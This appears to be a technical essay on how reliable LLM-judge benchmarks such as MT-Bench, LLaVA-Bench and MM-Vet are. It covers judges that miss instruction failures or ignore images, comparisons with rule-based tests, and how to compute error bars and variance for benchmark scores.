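Alpaca-7B trained on 4.4 million tokens, nearly as many as the 4.8 million for the Vicuna model trained on 3,000 conversations. Alpaca scored almost 3 points higher on MMLU but 1.4 points lower on MT-Bench. The kind of reply a model learns from seems to affect its MT-Bench score far more than the amount of training text.

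These figures fit Zheng and colleagues' explanation that a small data set can quickly teach a style GPT-4 prefers. But MMLU measures knowledge, and a few thousand good conversations could also have taught Vicuna to do what users ask. Showing that the score can rise without better instruction following would take a separate test of instruction following on the same models.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues raised a similar doubt in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's answers. At first the models seemed much better at following instructions, and crowdworkers rated their outputs as competitive with ChatGPT's. More targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT on tasks that the imitation data didn't cover well. They had picked up ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy. An LLM judge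 that agrees closely with human raters could make the same mistake as the crowdworkers.

### Comparison with IFEval

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, found that IFEval predicts what people like very well, even though its program gives no credit for style. Over 23 models, its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes, adjusted for style, was 0.919 under the more lenient of its two grading schemes and 0.880 under the strict one. Arena-Hard, which needs a judge and costs about $20 per model, reached 0.905.

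MT-Bench tracks human votes about as well on an older set of models. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, reports a rank correlation of 0.907 between MT-Bench and style-adjusted human votes for 20 leading models. If judged scores and IFEval both track human votes this closely, one might expect them to track each other.

The scores track instruction following over a wide range of models, but much less among the best ones. In the scores that Liu, Liu and Cohan published, the rank correlation between IFEval and Arena-Hard is about 0.83. For the ten models that people ranked highest, it falls to about 0.23.

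| Model | Chatbot Arena rank | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37 | 62.9 | 92.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71 | 70.3 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 103 | 28.7 | 79.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 104 | 27.5 | 56.5 |

Llama 3.3 70B has the highest IFEval score of all 23 models, but Mistral Small beats it on Arena-Hard. The judge and human voters both rate Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 1.5 32B almost the same, although the two models' IFEval scores differ by 23 points. The judge may have worked as intended here, since it agrees with the voters. A developer who needs a model to follow a required format would still want to know about that difference.

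A high correlation over many models can simply mean that large models are better than small ones at nearly everything. *IFMTBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow translation instructions, found this even in a comparison with IFEval, another test of instruction following. The rank correlation between the two was 0.92 over 15 models but 0.65 among the top eight.

Comparing models of the same size removes this effect. Feuer and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3 8B on different data and tested them on Arena-Hard and a group of instruction-following tests. The version trained on the Magpie data set scored 18.0 on Arena-Hard, while the version trained on the Tulu mix scored 4.3. On the instruction-following tests, the Tulu version scored higher, 43.8 to 36.6, a gap larger than the margin of error. Adding DPO more than doubled the Magpie version's Arena-Hard score, to 40.8, but raised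 its instruction-following score by only 1.9 points.

Across the six models in that comparison, the rank correlation between the two kinds of score is −0.77. Six models are too few to establish a general negative relationship. But all six are versions of one model, and researchers who cite a judged score usually make the same kind of comparison. High correlations across mixed sets of models are therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of score agree in these researchers' comparisons.

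### Can the judge tell when a model ignored an instruction?

The tests could diverge because judges also reward other qualities, or because they miss answers that don't follow the instruction. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) tested the second possibility directly. For one group of questions, the researchers had a weaker model answer the instruction and a stronger model answer a similar but different one. The stronger model's answer tends to look better, but it answers the wrong instruction.

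On the hard set that included these pairs, judges based on ChatGPT, LLaMA 2 and Falcon did worse than chance, preferring the attractive wrong answer more often than the right one. The best judge, based on GPT-4, was still well behind expert humans, though better prompting improved GPT-4 judges by about 10%. These pairs were built to mislead, so judges should make fewer such errors on ordinary MT-Bench answers. Current judges may also do better.

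There is also some evidence that MT-Bench penalizes failures to follow instructions. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, rewrote unclear instructions in preference data before training on it. In one of their setups, this raised the model's win rate on MT-Bench from 51.9% to 54.4% but lowered its single-answer score from 5.68 to 5.49. They report that drops like this often occur on tasks with strict output formats. If so, single-answer grading penalizes formatting errors, even though the grading prompt doesn't mention instructions. But the drop is small and could be due to chance.

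### Instructions about images

*MIA-Bench* (Qian, Ye and colleagues, 2024) divides each of its 400 image prompts into components whose points add up to 10. One prompt asks the model to imagine being the dog in a picture and to list two objects it can see without moving its head, in bullet points and within 20 words. Taking the dog's viewpoint is worth 4 points, and each of the other three requirements is worth 2.

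Three models scored 8 on this prompt for different reasons. GPT-4o listed a car that the dog couldn't see, InternVL named three objects, and XComposer2 didn't use bullet points. A LLaVA model got all 10 points for "Microphone stand" and "Guitar". This three-word answer is exactly what the prompt asked for, but a judge told to reward detail would probably give it a low score. MIA-Bench uses GPT-4o as its judge, so it is less objective than IFEval. Its advantage is that the judge has to mark each requirement separately.

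Qian and colleagues list MIA-Bench and MM-Vet scores for six models, and the two sets of scores have a rank correlation of only 0.43. Gemini 1.0 Pro is third on MM-Vet and last on MIA-Bench, while Claude 3 Opus is fifth on MM-Vet and third on MIA-Bench. This difference is not surprising, because MM-Vet mostly checks whether the content is right.

Training experiments are more relevant to claims about preserved alignment. The table combines results from Qian and colleagues with those from *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which trained LLaVA-1.5 with DPO on human preferences.

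| Model and further training | LLaVA-Bench | MIA-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B, 5,000 examples with detailed instructions | 85.8 → 83.4 | 69.16 → 78.85 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B, the same examples plus LLaVA's original data | 85.8 → 75.8 | 69.16 → 78.90 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 90.03 → 88.20 | 61.15 → 64.30 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, DPO | 90.46 → 98.36 | 70.34 → 70.72 |

In the first three rows, the model got better at following detailed instructions while its LLaVA-Bench score fell. In the last row, its LLaVA-Bench score rose by almost 8 points while its MIA-Bench score hardly changed. A researcher with only the LLaVA-Bench scores would misjudge the change in instruction following in all four cases.

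MIA-Bench isn't necessarily the better test of damage, because it missed a loss that LLaVA-Bench reflected. In the second row, the model's score on TextVQA, which asks about text in images, fell from 64.3 to 54.2, so the model had lost some ability to read images.

Newer tests do not use a judge. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses coded rules to check 52 types of instruction in Chinese and English, and each image prompt combines three on average. Some images contain a printed task, but the user asks the model only to transcribe the text. The program passes a reply if fewer than about 10% of the characters differ from the printed text. A model that solves the task instead of transcribing it fails, even if its solution is correct and well written.

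Rules checked by code have their own weakness, because a model can pass them without using the image. *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (2026) gives an example from an earlier test, MM-IFEval, in which a model met the text requirement without receiving the image. Passing the check showed that the model could follow a rule about wording, but not that it could understand a picture.

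### When short answers lower the score

Short-answer training is a common reason that judged scores disagree with other tests. Many image data sets pair a question with a one-word answer, and a model trained on them may learn to answer everything that way. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, which introduced LLaVA-1.5, compares two answers to a question about the color of a man's shirt, "Yellow" and a full sentence saying that the man is wearing a yellow shirt. Both show the same understanding of the picture, but a judge that rewards detail has a reason to prefer the sentence.

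InstructBLIP was trained partly on such data sets. On SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test about images and video, its smaller version scored 53.4, far above the original LLaVA's 33.5. But on LLaVA-Bench, where a judge scores the answers, it did slightly worse than LLaVA, with 60.9 against 62.8.

Part of that SEED-Bench gap may come from answer format, because the original LLaVA had little training in giving short answers. Xiao and colleagues point out that automatic tests often mark a correct answer wrong because the program can't extract it from the reply. Each test may therefore have underrated the model trained on the other format.

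Defenders of the judged score can reply that a terse answer often serves the user worse. In one example from the LLaVA-1.5 paper, a user asks whether a picture is unusual and adds, "Please explain in detail." InstructBLIP answers "yes", which fails to follow the instruction, so a judge should mark it down. Results on MIA-Bench support this view. InstructBLIP-13B scored 38.16 overall, and LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 63.55. InstructBLIP-13B also did much worse at keeping to length limits, with 39.57 against 70.15, so its low scores don't come only from a judge's preference for long answers.

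The LLaVA-1.5 paper also helps explain why InstructBLIP scores low on MT-Bench when an irrelevant photograph is attached. During instruction tuning, InstructBLIP's developers trained only the module that passes image information to the language model, so this training can't have lowered the score by changing the language model itself. More likely, the image vectors pushed the model toward short replies.

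Short-answer training doesn't have to lower a judged score. The LLaVA-1.5 paper added "Answer the question using a single word or phrase" to the questions in its short-answer examples, so that the model could learn to be brief on request instead of all the time. Together with more data, higher image resolution and other changes, this raised the 7B LLaVA's score from 33.5 to 58.6 on SEED-Bench and from 62.8 to 65.4 on LLaVA-Bench.

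A developer who sees a drop in score can ask the model the same questions again and explicitly request detailed answers. If the score recovers, the model has mainly changed its default answer length, which matters more to someone who wants a picture explained than to someone asking for the color of a shirt. If the score doesn't recover, the model has either lost some ability or stopped following the request for detail.

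## Can a judge grade an answer about a picture?

The judges in LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet read text instead of the picture, so they can check only the details that the text contains. If a model writes that the milk carton in a photograph has a blue label, and the text doesn't mention a label, the judge can't tell whether the model is right. Developers can now use judges that accept images, but many of these judges make little use of the picture.

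### What a description can settle

LLaVA-Bench's refrigerator photograph illustrates the limit. Liu and colleagues describe the refrigerator's contents by position. On the left are a box of strawberries with a small bag of baby carrots on top, and a stack of sauce containers behind them. In the middle are a green plastic box, an unidentified bag on top of it, and a carton of milk. On the right are a box of blueberries, three yogurts, and a container with unknown contents.

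The table lists statements that an answer might make, invented here for illustration.

| Statement in an answer | Relevant part of the description | Can the judge check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The blueberry yogurt is made by Fage | Names Fage | Yes, it is true |
| The blueberry yogurt is made by Chobani | Names Fage | Yes, it is false |
| The carrots are under the strawberries | Puts the carrots on top | Yes, it is false |
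| The milk carton has a blue label | Mentions only the carton | No |
| The green box contains spinach | Mentions only the box | No |
| One small yogurt is strawberry-flavored | Lists one cup's flavor as unknown | No |
| There is a jar of pickles next to the milk | Mentions no jar | Only if the judge assumes the list is complete |

For the last four statements, the judge needs a rule about details missing from the description, and neither benchmark's prompt contains one. If the judge accepts everything the description doesn't contradict, it will accept invented details. Rejecting everything the description doesn't confirm would penalize a model for correctly reporting details that the description omits.

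In *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026), the judge, GPT-4o mini, marks an answer wrong only if it contradicts or is inconsistent with the reference answer. This is a sensible way to check whether a model answered a short question correctly, but a model could give the right answer, add invented details, and still pass.

The captions and object boxes in the COCO set give the judge less information. In an example of this format, the captions mention a black vehicle and luggage in a parking garage, and the boxes locate people, a backpack and suitcases. The judge could check a suitcase's rough location but not its color.

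### The case for leaving the picture out

For the In-the-Wild set, a person looked carefully at each photograph once and described it in writing. The judge grades every model's answer against that same description and doesn't receive the image, so it can't misread it. The writers could also mark uncertainty. In the ramen photograph, for example, they describe one side dish as an orange spice, "possibly garlic sauce".

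A judge can find many mistakes in answers about pictures without seeing the picture. Liu and colleagues tested this on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. When LLaVA and a text-only GPT-4 chose different answers, GPT-4 considered both and decided. On questions that came with an image, accuracy rose from 88.0% to 89.0%, although GPT-4 never received the images. Liu and colleagues explain that some of these questions don't need the image, so GPT-4 could correct LLaVA's reasoning.

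A text-only judge does best when it is given a written account of the visual facts it needs. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) supplies its judge with the correct visual fact for each question. One of the paper's authors looked at the images and accepted at least 99% of the judge's decisions for each of six models. The author could see each decision beforehand, which probably raised the figure somewhat. The result is still consistent with VisIT-Bench, where a text-only GPT-4 usually recognized clear winners from a description written for each request.

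The argument for showing the judge the image is that no one can write down everything in a photograph. A model asked to describe the refrigerator in detail may mention thirty things, and the person who wrote the description could not have known which ones. A judge with the image could look for each of them, but whether it does has to be tested.

### GPT-4V as a judge

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of whether multimodal models can grade answers about pictures. They took 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 data sets, covering photographs, charts, math problems and other material, and collected about 17,000 answers from six multimodal models. Eleven multimodal models then judged the answers. Six of the paper's authors provided the human judgments.

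The judges scored single answers from 1 to 5, compared pairs of answers with ties allowed, and put several answers in order (batch ranking). Chen and colleagues measured how well the scores correlated with human scores and what share of the pairwise verdicts matched human verdicts. For ranking, they used an edit distance, which is roughly the share of positions that would have to change to turn the judge's order into the human one. It is 0 for identical rankings and 0.5 when two neighbors in a list of four are swapped.

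GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model to accept images, did best on all three tasks. Chen and colleagues also tried judging without the image on a sample of about a tenth of the data, using either a model-written description or no visual information.

| Task | With the image | With a description | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring (correlation) | 0.490 | 0.435 | 0.299 |
| Pairs, ties counted | 0.636 | 0.544 | 0.491 |
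| Pairs, no ties | 0.773 | 0.878 | 0.868 |
| Ranking (distance, lower is better) | 0.361 | 0.400 | 0.394 |

A correlation of 0.490 means that GPT-4V's scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in the human scores. GPT-4V agreed with humans much better when it compared pairs of answers. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which reuses these answers and human scores, makes the same distinction in its title. The distinction matters for LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet because both rely on scores. On the questions that Chen and colleagues took from MM-Vet, GPT-4V's correlation was even lower, at 0.326. It had the image but no reference answer, so for these questions a written answer may well help a judge more than the picture does.

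On pairs without ties, GPT-4V agreed with people more often when it had a description than when it had the image. But it did almost as well with neither, so the description can't explain the agreement. In most of these pairs, the better answer was apparently recognizable from its wording alone. Chen and colleagues take the result as a sign that text-only models could judge multimodal tasks if they had good descriptions. The scoring results are better evidence for this, since there the description made up for most of what the judge lost without the image.

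Descriptions did not help every judge. They lowered the scoring correlations of GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and Mixtral. GPT-4V could also be misled by its own reading of the image. When Chen and colleagues had it work through the instruction and the image in separate steps before judging, its scoring correlation on ten of the data sets fell from 0.557 to 0.299. They suggest that mistakes in the early steps carried over into the verdict, a risk that a text-only judge avoids.

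### The pull of the more informative answer

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, tested newer judges on the same pairs and found that the image still made little difference. GPT-4o picked the answer people preferred 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. On VL-RewardBench, a harder set of pairs, it scored 61.1% with the image and 57.9% without it.

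In one example, the question is what a park is called. One answer correctly explains that the name isn't visible, while the other gives a name and claims that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge preferred the answer with the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, answered that the image doesn't show the name.

To find out how common this is, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o read each pair of answers without the image and decide which was more informative. When people had preferred the more informative answer, GPT-4o as judge agreed with them 85.3% of the time. When people had preferred the less informative one, usually because the other was wrong, it agreed only 26.3% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

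The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated for GPT-4o, which helped define the two groups it was then tested on. But the gap was also 40.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 52.9 for Llama 3.2 Vision 90B, so the problem isn't confined to one model. A preference for length doesn't fully explain it either, because GPT-4o's gap was still 44.6 points on pairs of similar length.

Zou and colleagues also tested image-reading judges with two kinds of extra text, which resemble the designs of LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet. The judge either wrote a caption first and used it while judging, or wrote its own answer and used that as a reference. Neither method raised GPT-4o's accuracy. Judges tended to accept details that the caption didn't cover and to reject details that the reference answer didn't cover. One judge marked down an answer for correctly stating the position of a sign that the reference had left out.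 A careful person would write better text than these judges did, but both errors are what we would expect from the refrigerator example.

Their own remedy does better. The judge corrects both answers against the image and merges them into one reference, which therefore covers whatever the answers mention. It then compares each original answer with the reference. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 75.8% overall and to 45.3% on the pairs where the less informative answer was better. The second figure is a large improvement but still below chance. *MJ1* (2026) uses a related sequence, in which the judge describes the images, splits the answers into separate claims, and checks each claim against its description. Because the description comes first, it can omit the detail that a claim is about.

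### Do these judges ignore the image?

A small drop in accuracy without the image doesn't prove that a judge ignores the image when it has one. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, note that in most test pairs the answer that fits the image is also the more fluent one. A judge can then reach the right verdict either by using the image or by favoring the more fluent answer.

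A more direct test paired a correct piece of reasoning about an image with a copy that changed one visual claim. The copy was still fluent, so only the image could reveal the error. A judge passed if it scored the correct version higher. A judge that couldn't see the image would pass at most half the time, because ties counted as failures.

On average across four data sets, Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 87% of the time, GPT-4o 65%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 50% and Llama 3.2 Vision 48%. Of the 36 results from all nine judges on the four data sets, 27 were above 50%. Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that the judges do use the image, which seems right for most of them. However, GPT-4o failed to penalize the false claim in about a third of cases, and two of the data sets have only 16 and 22 items.

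Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better when the judges had to select the best of several answers about charts. It chose a visually wrong answer 11% of the time, the lowest rate of any judge tested, compared with 71% for Llama 3.2 Vision. A judge may therefore detect an invented detail when choosing among answers but not deduct points for it when scoring.

### MM-JudgeBias

In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) ran the broadest test of image-reading judges. They collected images from 29 benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new questions about them. Human reviewers discarded any question that a model could answer without the image. Three models of varying strength wrote the answers. Each of 26 multimodal judges then scored an answer from 1 to 10 twice, once with the original material and once after an alteration. The test had 1,804 items, about 200 for each of nine alterations.

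Five alterations remove or replace something essential, so the score should fall. The other four should leave it unchanged. With y for the original score and y′ for the score after the alteration, the two measures are

deviation = (y − y′) / (y − 1), or 0 if the score rises

conformity = 1 − |y − y′| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

Deviation is the share of the available marks that the judge deducted. It is 0.5 if a 9 becomes a 5, and 0 if the 9 doesn't change. Conformity measures how stable the score is, and it is 0.86 if an 8 becomes a 7. The best result on both measures is 1.

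| Alteration | Score should | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Black image in place of the picture | Fall | 0.287 |
| Question removed | Fall | 0.317 |
| Black image and no question | Fall | 0.547 |
| Unrelated picture | Fall | 0.516 |
| Unrelated question | Fall | 0.976 |
| Detailed caption added to the question | Stay the same | 0.856 |
| Unrelated picture added to a text-only question | Stay the same | 0.905 |
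| Picture rotated, recolored or otherwise processed | Stay the same | 0.835 |
| Question or keyword printed on the picture | Stay the same | 0.874 |

The judges almost always detected answers that didn't fit the question, but they were much worse at detecting answers that didn't fit the picture. When the picture was black, so that nothing in the answer had any visual support, they deducted only 29% of the available marks on average. Only four of the 26 judge models deducted more than half.

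Judges differ greatly. The table shows some of the differences, with reasoning turned on for models that offer it. The last column averages all nine results.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated picture | Black image and no question | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.988 | 0.869 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.917 | 0.858 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 | 0.596 | 0.675 |
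| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 0.200 | 0.616 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.049 | 0.160 | 0.138 | 0.570 |
| Prometheus-Vision-13B | 0.163 | 0.166 | 0.362 | 0.563 |

The overall figures overstate how well the judges did. A judge that gave every answer the same score would get 0 on five alterations and 1 on the other four, for an average of 0.44, which is not far below GPT-4.1 mini's 0.570. The result for Prometheus-Vision shows that special training for judging didn't solve the problem. General ability didn't solve it either, since GPT-5.1 did worse than the older o3.

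The judges' written explanations help show what goes wrong. One question asked whether the figures in a financial report added up to its stated total. After Lee and colleagues replaced the report with a picture of elephants, the judge wrote that the picture was unrelated but that this didn't affect the task, and graded only the answer's internal consistency. In another case, an answer called a travel bag a laptop bag. The judge scored it appropriately at first, but accepted it once the question included a caption that mentioned the bag's flat, rectangular shape.

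Some of the test's expectations are debatable. A judge can often guess a missing question from the answer, so giving the same score without it may be reasonable. Some of the processed pictures are mirrored, which swaps left and right. A judge that receives a black image may assume a technical fault and give the answer the benefit of the doubt.

Lee and colleagues tested the last possibility by letting three judges decline to give a score. With both the question and the picture missing, GPT-5 mini declined 87% of the time, so its poor result there came largely from having to produce a number. With only the picture missing, it declined 9% of the time, and when it did give a score, it still deducted only about a tenth of the available marks. The results with unrelated pictures are harder to explain this way, because the judge had a picture that plainly didn't match.

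Better instructions help somewhat. When the prompt made GPT-5 mini inspect the question, picture and answer separately, its score for black images rose from 0.111 to 0.372. But it became slightly less stable under harmless changes and worse at penalizing answers to the wrong question.

### Choosing a judge for the question

A text-only judge works well when the correct answer is short and a person has written it down. This covers much of MM-Vet, including questions about text in images, sums and named objects, as well as LLaVA-Bench questions such as the brand of the blueberry yogurt. A text-only judge is also safer for questions that the picture can't answer, like the one about the park, provided the person who wrote the answer noted this, because a judge that sees the image may prefer a confident made-up answer.

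Answers to requests for a detailed description are the hardest to grade. For these, a text-only judge needs help from one that can see the image. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 are plausible candidates, but GPT-4.1 mini is not. A developer could give such a judge both the picture and the human-written description, and first test it on answers with a planted false detail. Having the judge choose between two answers would be better still.

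Invented details can probably raise a LLaVA-Bench score, because the judge rewards detail but can catch only the errors that the image description reveals. None of these studies added false details to LLaVA-Bench answers and graded them again, so the size of the effect is unknown. If unsupported details earned one extra mark on 20 of the 60 In-the-Wild questions, and the reference answers averaged 9, the relative score would rise by 3.7 points. That is close to the 4.1 points that the smaller LLaVA gained from training on answers rewritten in its own style.

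Adding details helps a model less on MM-Vet, because they can't improve the score of a reply that already contains every required element, but the judge may not penalize false details either. A model that often invents details could therefore score well on MM-Vet without the score revealing it, and on LLaVA-Bench the invented details might even make its replies look better. When Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4V on MM-Vet, they asked it for short and concise replies, which left it little room to add false details.

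## Are the reported differences larger than the noise?

A model's score would change if the benchmark had different questions, or if the model answered the same questions again, even if the judge never made a mistake. A gain is evidence that a training method works only if it is clearly larger than this variation. Few of the papers discussed so far report enough to check this directly, but the numbers they do report allow rough estimates.

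### Five things that can change a score

| What can change | How a developer can measure the effect |
|---|---|
| The questions | Calculate it from the spread of marks across questions |
| The model's answers | Have the model answer the same questions again |
| The judge's marks | Have the judge grade the same answers again |
| The choice of judge | Have several judges grade the same answers |
| The training run | Train the model again with a different random seed |

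Evaluations often treat a model as if it always gave the same output, according to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*. How much each kind of variation matters depends on the claim. If a developer claims only that one released model is better than another, variation between training runs is irrelevant, because both models are fixed. The claim that DPO repairs the damage from image training is broader, and a second training run with the same data and settings might not support it.

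Repeat runs can't show how much a score depends on the choice of questions, because every run uses the same ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. If each model gives the same answers every time, repeat runs show no variation. But a fresh set of 100 similar questions would typically change each model's total by about 5, so a lead of two questions is little evidence that the second model is better.

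### The standard error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. If s is the standard deviation of the marks across n questions, the standard error of the average mark is

SE = s / √n

The average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. This interval covers variation from the choice of questions and from randomness in the model's answers and the judge's marks, since that randomness adds to the spread. It does not cover variation from using a different judge or repeating the training run. The calculation also assumes a random sample of questions, but researchers wrote the MT-Bench questions by hand, so the standard error describes uncertainty about similar questions rather than everything users ask.

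For the difference between models A and B on the same questions, the formula is

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' marks. Some questions are hard for both models, which makes r positive and the standard error smaller. If a paper reports only the two averages, a reader has to guess r or set it to zero, and setting it to zero usually overstates the standard error. Miller therefore recommends that developers calculate the difference on each question and publish the standard error of the average difference.

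When two models have equal standard errors and r is 0.5, the difference between their scores has the same standard error as either score. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that this is a good approximation on many benchmarks. All of those benchmarks mark answers right or wrong, so the rule may not hold exactly for scores from a judge.

### Questions that share a conversation or an image

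The formula assumes that the questions are independent. MT-Bench has 160 marks, but they come from 80 conversations, and a poor first answer tends to lower both marks. If the two marks in a conversation have a correlation of ρ, the correct standard error is

SE = (s / √160) · √(1 + ρ)

If the two marks in a conversation have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the standard error is 22% larger than the simple formula gives. With ρ = 1, the second turn adds no information and the effective number of questions is 80. A developer can avoid estimating ρ by averaging the two marks in each conversation and applying the simple formula to the 80 averages.

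LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild) has the same problem, because its 60 questions share 24 images. A model that mistakes the ramen for another dish may lose marks on every question about that photograph. With an average of 2.5 questions per image and a correlation of 0.3 between scores on the same image, the standard error grows by about 20%. MM-Vet is hardly affected, since it has 218 questions on 200 images.

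The correction can be large. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. On MGSM, which repeats each math problem in several languages, the standard error almost doubled. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that the usual correction also tends to underestimate the standard error when there are few groups. With only 24 images, the corrected figure may therefore still be too small.

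Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that these standard formulas are unreliable for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, and usually understate the uncertainty. All three benchmarks are about that size or smaller, so the estimates below may well understate it too.

### What the published error bars cover

MM-Vet scores come with error bars of 0.1 to 0.6 points. Yu and colleagues obtained them by having GPT-4 grade the same answers five times, so they cover only inconsistency in GPT-4's grading. In their results, OpenFlamingo scored 24.8 ± 0.2 and the smaller LLaVA 23.8 ± 0.6. But the standard error from having only 218 questions could be as high as 2.9 points for each model, so the result doesn't show which is better.

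Liu and colleagues measured two kinds of variation on LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild). They had GPT-4 grade one set of answers three times, as described earlier, and also had LLaVA answer the questions three times. The table gives the average relative scores and their standard deviations.

| Type of question | Three sets of answers | One set, graded three times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 57.3 ± 1.9 | 58.8 ± 0.6 |
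| Detailed description | 52.5 ± 6.3 | 49.2 ± 0.8 |
| Reasoning | 81.7 ± 1.8 | 81.4 ± 0.3 |
| All questions | 67.3 ± 2.0 | 66.7 ± 0.3 |

On detailed descriptions, the score had a standard deviation of 6.3 points when LLaVA answered again, but only 0.8 when GPT-4 graded again. A long description gives a model many chances to mention something different or get something wrong. Each standard deviation comes from only three runs, so the true value could be half as large or several times larger. Even so, the difference between 6.3 and 0.8 is unlikely to be due to chance.

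If two models each vary by 2.0 points from run to run, the difference between them varies by 2.0 × √2, or about 2.8 points. The smaller LLaVA gained 4.1 points when it trained on answers rewritten in its own style, only about 1.5 times that variation. LLaVA's 29-point lead over BLIP-2 is far too large to be noise.

Grading the same answers again is therefore a poor use of judge calls. MM-Vet's procedure uses five judge calls per answer to remove an error of a few tenths of a point. A developer could instead have the model answer each question five times and grade each answer once. This would take the same number of judge calls, and averaging the scores would also remove most of the variation in the answers.

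Making the model's output less random does not solve the problem. Li and colleagues ran each benchmark once, mostly with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. A second run would probably have given almost the same score, but that doesn't make the first score more accurate. If a model gets one question right 55% of the time and another 45% of the time when its answers are sampled, greedy decoding can make it always get the first right and always get the second wrong.

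Miller shows the drawback of greedy decoding with a hypothetical true-or-false test on which the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With normal sampling, the variance per question is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from the questions and 1/6 from the randomness of the answers. Averaging over repeated answers can remove the 1/6. With greedy decoding, the variance is still 1/4, but all of it comes from the questions, so averaging does not reduce it.

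### The MM-Vet gain from 36.3 to 41.2

DPO raised the larger LLaVA's MM-Vet score by 4.9 points. The published results don't include the marks for each question, but they are enough to calculate an upper limit for the standard error. Marks between 0 and 1 are most spread out when every mark is either 0 or 1, and in that case the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the average mark. For the two models this gives

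SE before DPO = √(0.363 × 0.637 / 218) = 0.033

SE after DPO = √(0.412 × 0.588 / 218) = 0.033

Each score therefore has a standard error of at most 3.3 points. The table shows the resulting uncertainty in the gain, which depends on how closely the two models' marks are correlated.

| Assumed correlation | Standard error of the gain | Gain in standard errors | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
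| 0 (unpaired) | 4.7 | 1.1 | −4.2 to 14.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 1.5 | −1.6 to 11.4 |
| 0.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 | −0.9 to 10.7 |
| 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0.8 to 9.0 |

A difference is conventionally called statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens only 5% of the time when two models are equally good. The gain is significant if the correlation is above about 0.71, which is possible because one model is a lightly retrained copy of the other. MM-Vet also gives partial marks, so the true standard error is smaller than these limits. With a correlation of 0.6, the gain would be significant if the true variance were about 28% below the limit.

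So the gain may well be real, but the published averages don't establish it. Li and colleagues could settle this from the scores on each question, without running anything again. The evidence is better for the smaller LLaVA, whose MM-Vet score rose by 9.3 points after DPO. That is about 2.0 standard errors even with a correlation of zero, and 2.9 with a correlation of 0.5.

### Where the variation in MT-Bench scores comes from

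MT-Bench marks run from 1 to 10, so a limit calculated in the same way would be too loose to be useful. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) provide better figures in *CyclicJudge*. They had five models each answer every MT-Bench question ten times and grade all the answers, which gave 4,000 marks per model. They averaged the marks for the two turns, so each conversation counts once.

They then divided the variance of each model's marks into four parts. If a benchmark has n questions, the model answers each one m times, and K judges from a panel of J grade every answer, the variance of the final score is

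Var = V_question / n + V_answer / (n·m) + V_rest / (n·m·K) + (V_judge / K) · (J − K) / (J − 1)

V_question measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model, and V_answer measures how much its answers to the same question differ in quality. V_judge measures how lenient or strict the judges are on average. V_rest covers everything else, including a judge's tendency to be strict on some questions and lenient on others. The table gives the estimates for the weakest model and one of the strongest.

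| Part | Qwen 2.5 7B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| V_question | 1.530 | 0.393 |
| V_answer | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| V_rest | 1.486 | 0.830 |
| V_judge | 0.947 | 0.427 |

Adding questions reduces the first three parts of the variance but not the last. With 80 questions, one answer each and one judge, the first three parts for Qwen add up to (1.530 + 0.266 + 1.486) / 80 = 0.041, which gives a standard error of 0.20. For the other four models, the standard error is between 0.12 and 0.17. The estimate of zero for Claude's answers means only that their variation was too small to detect.

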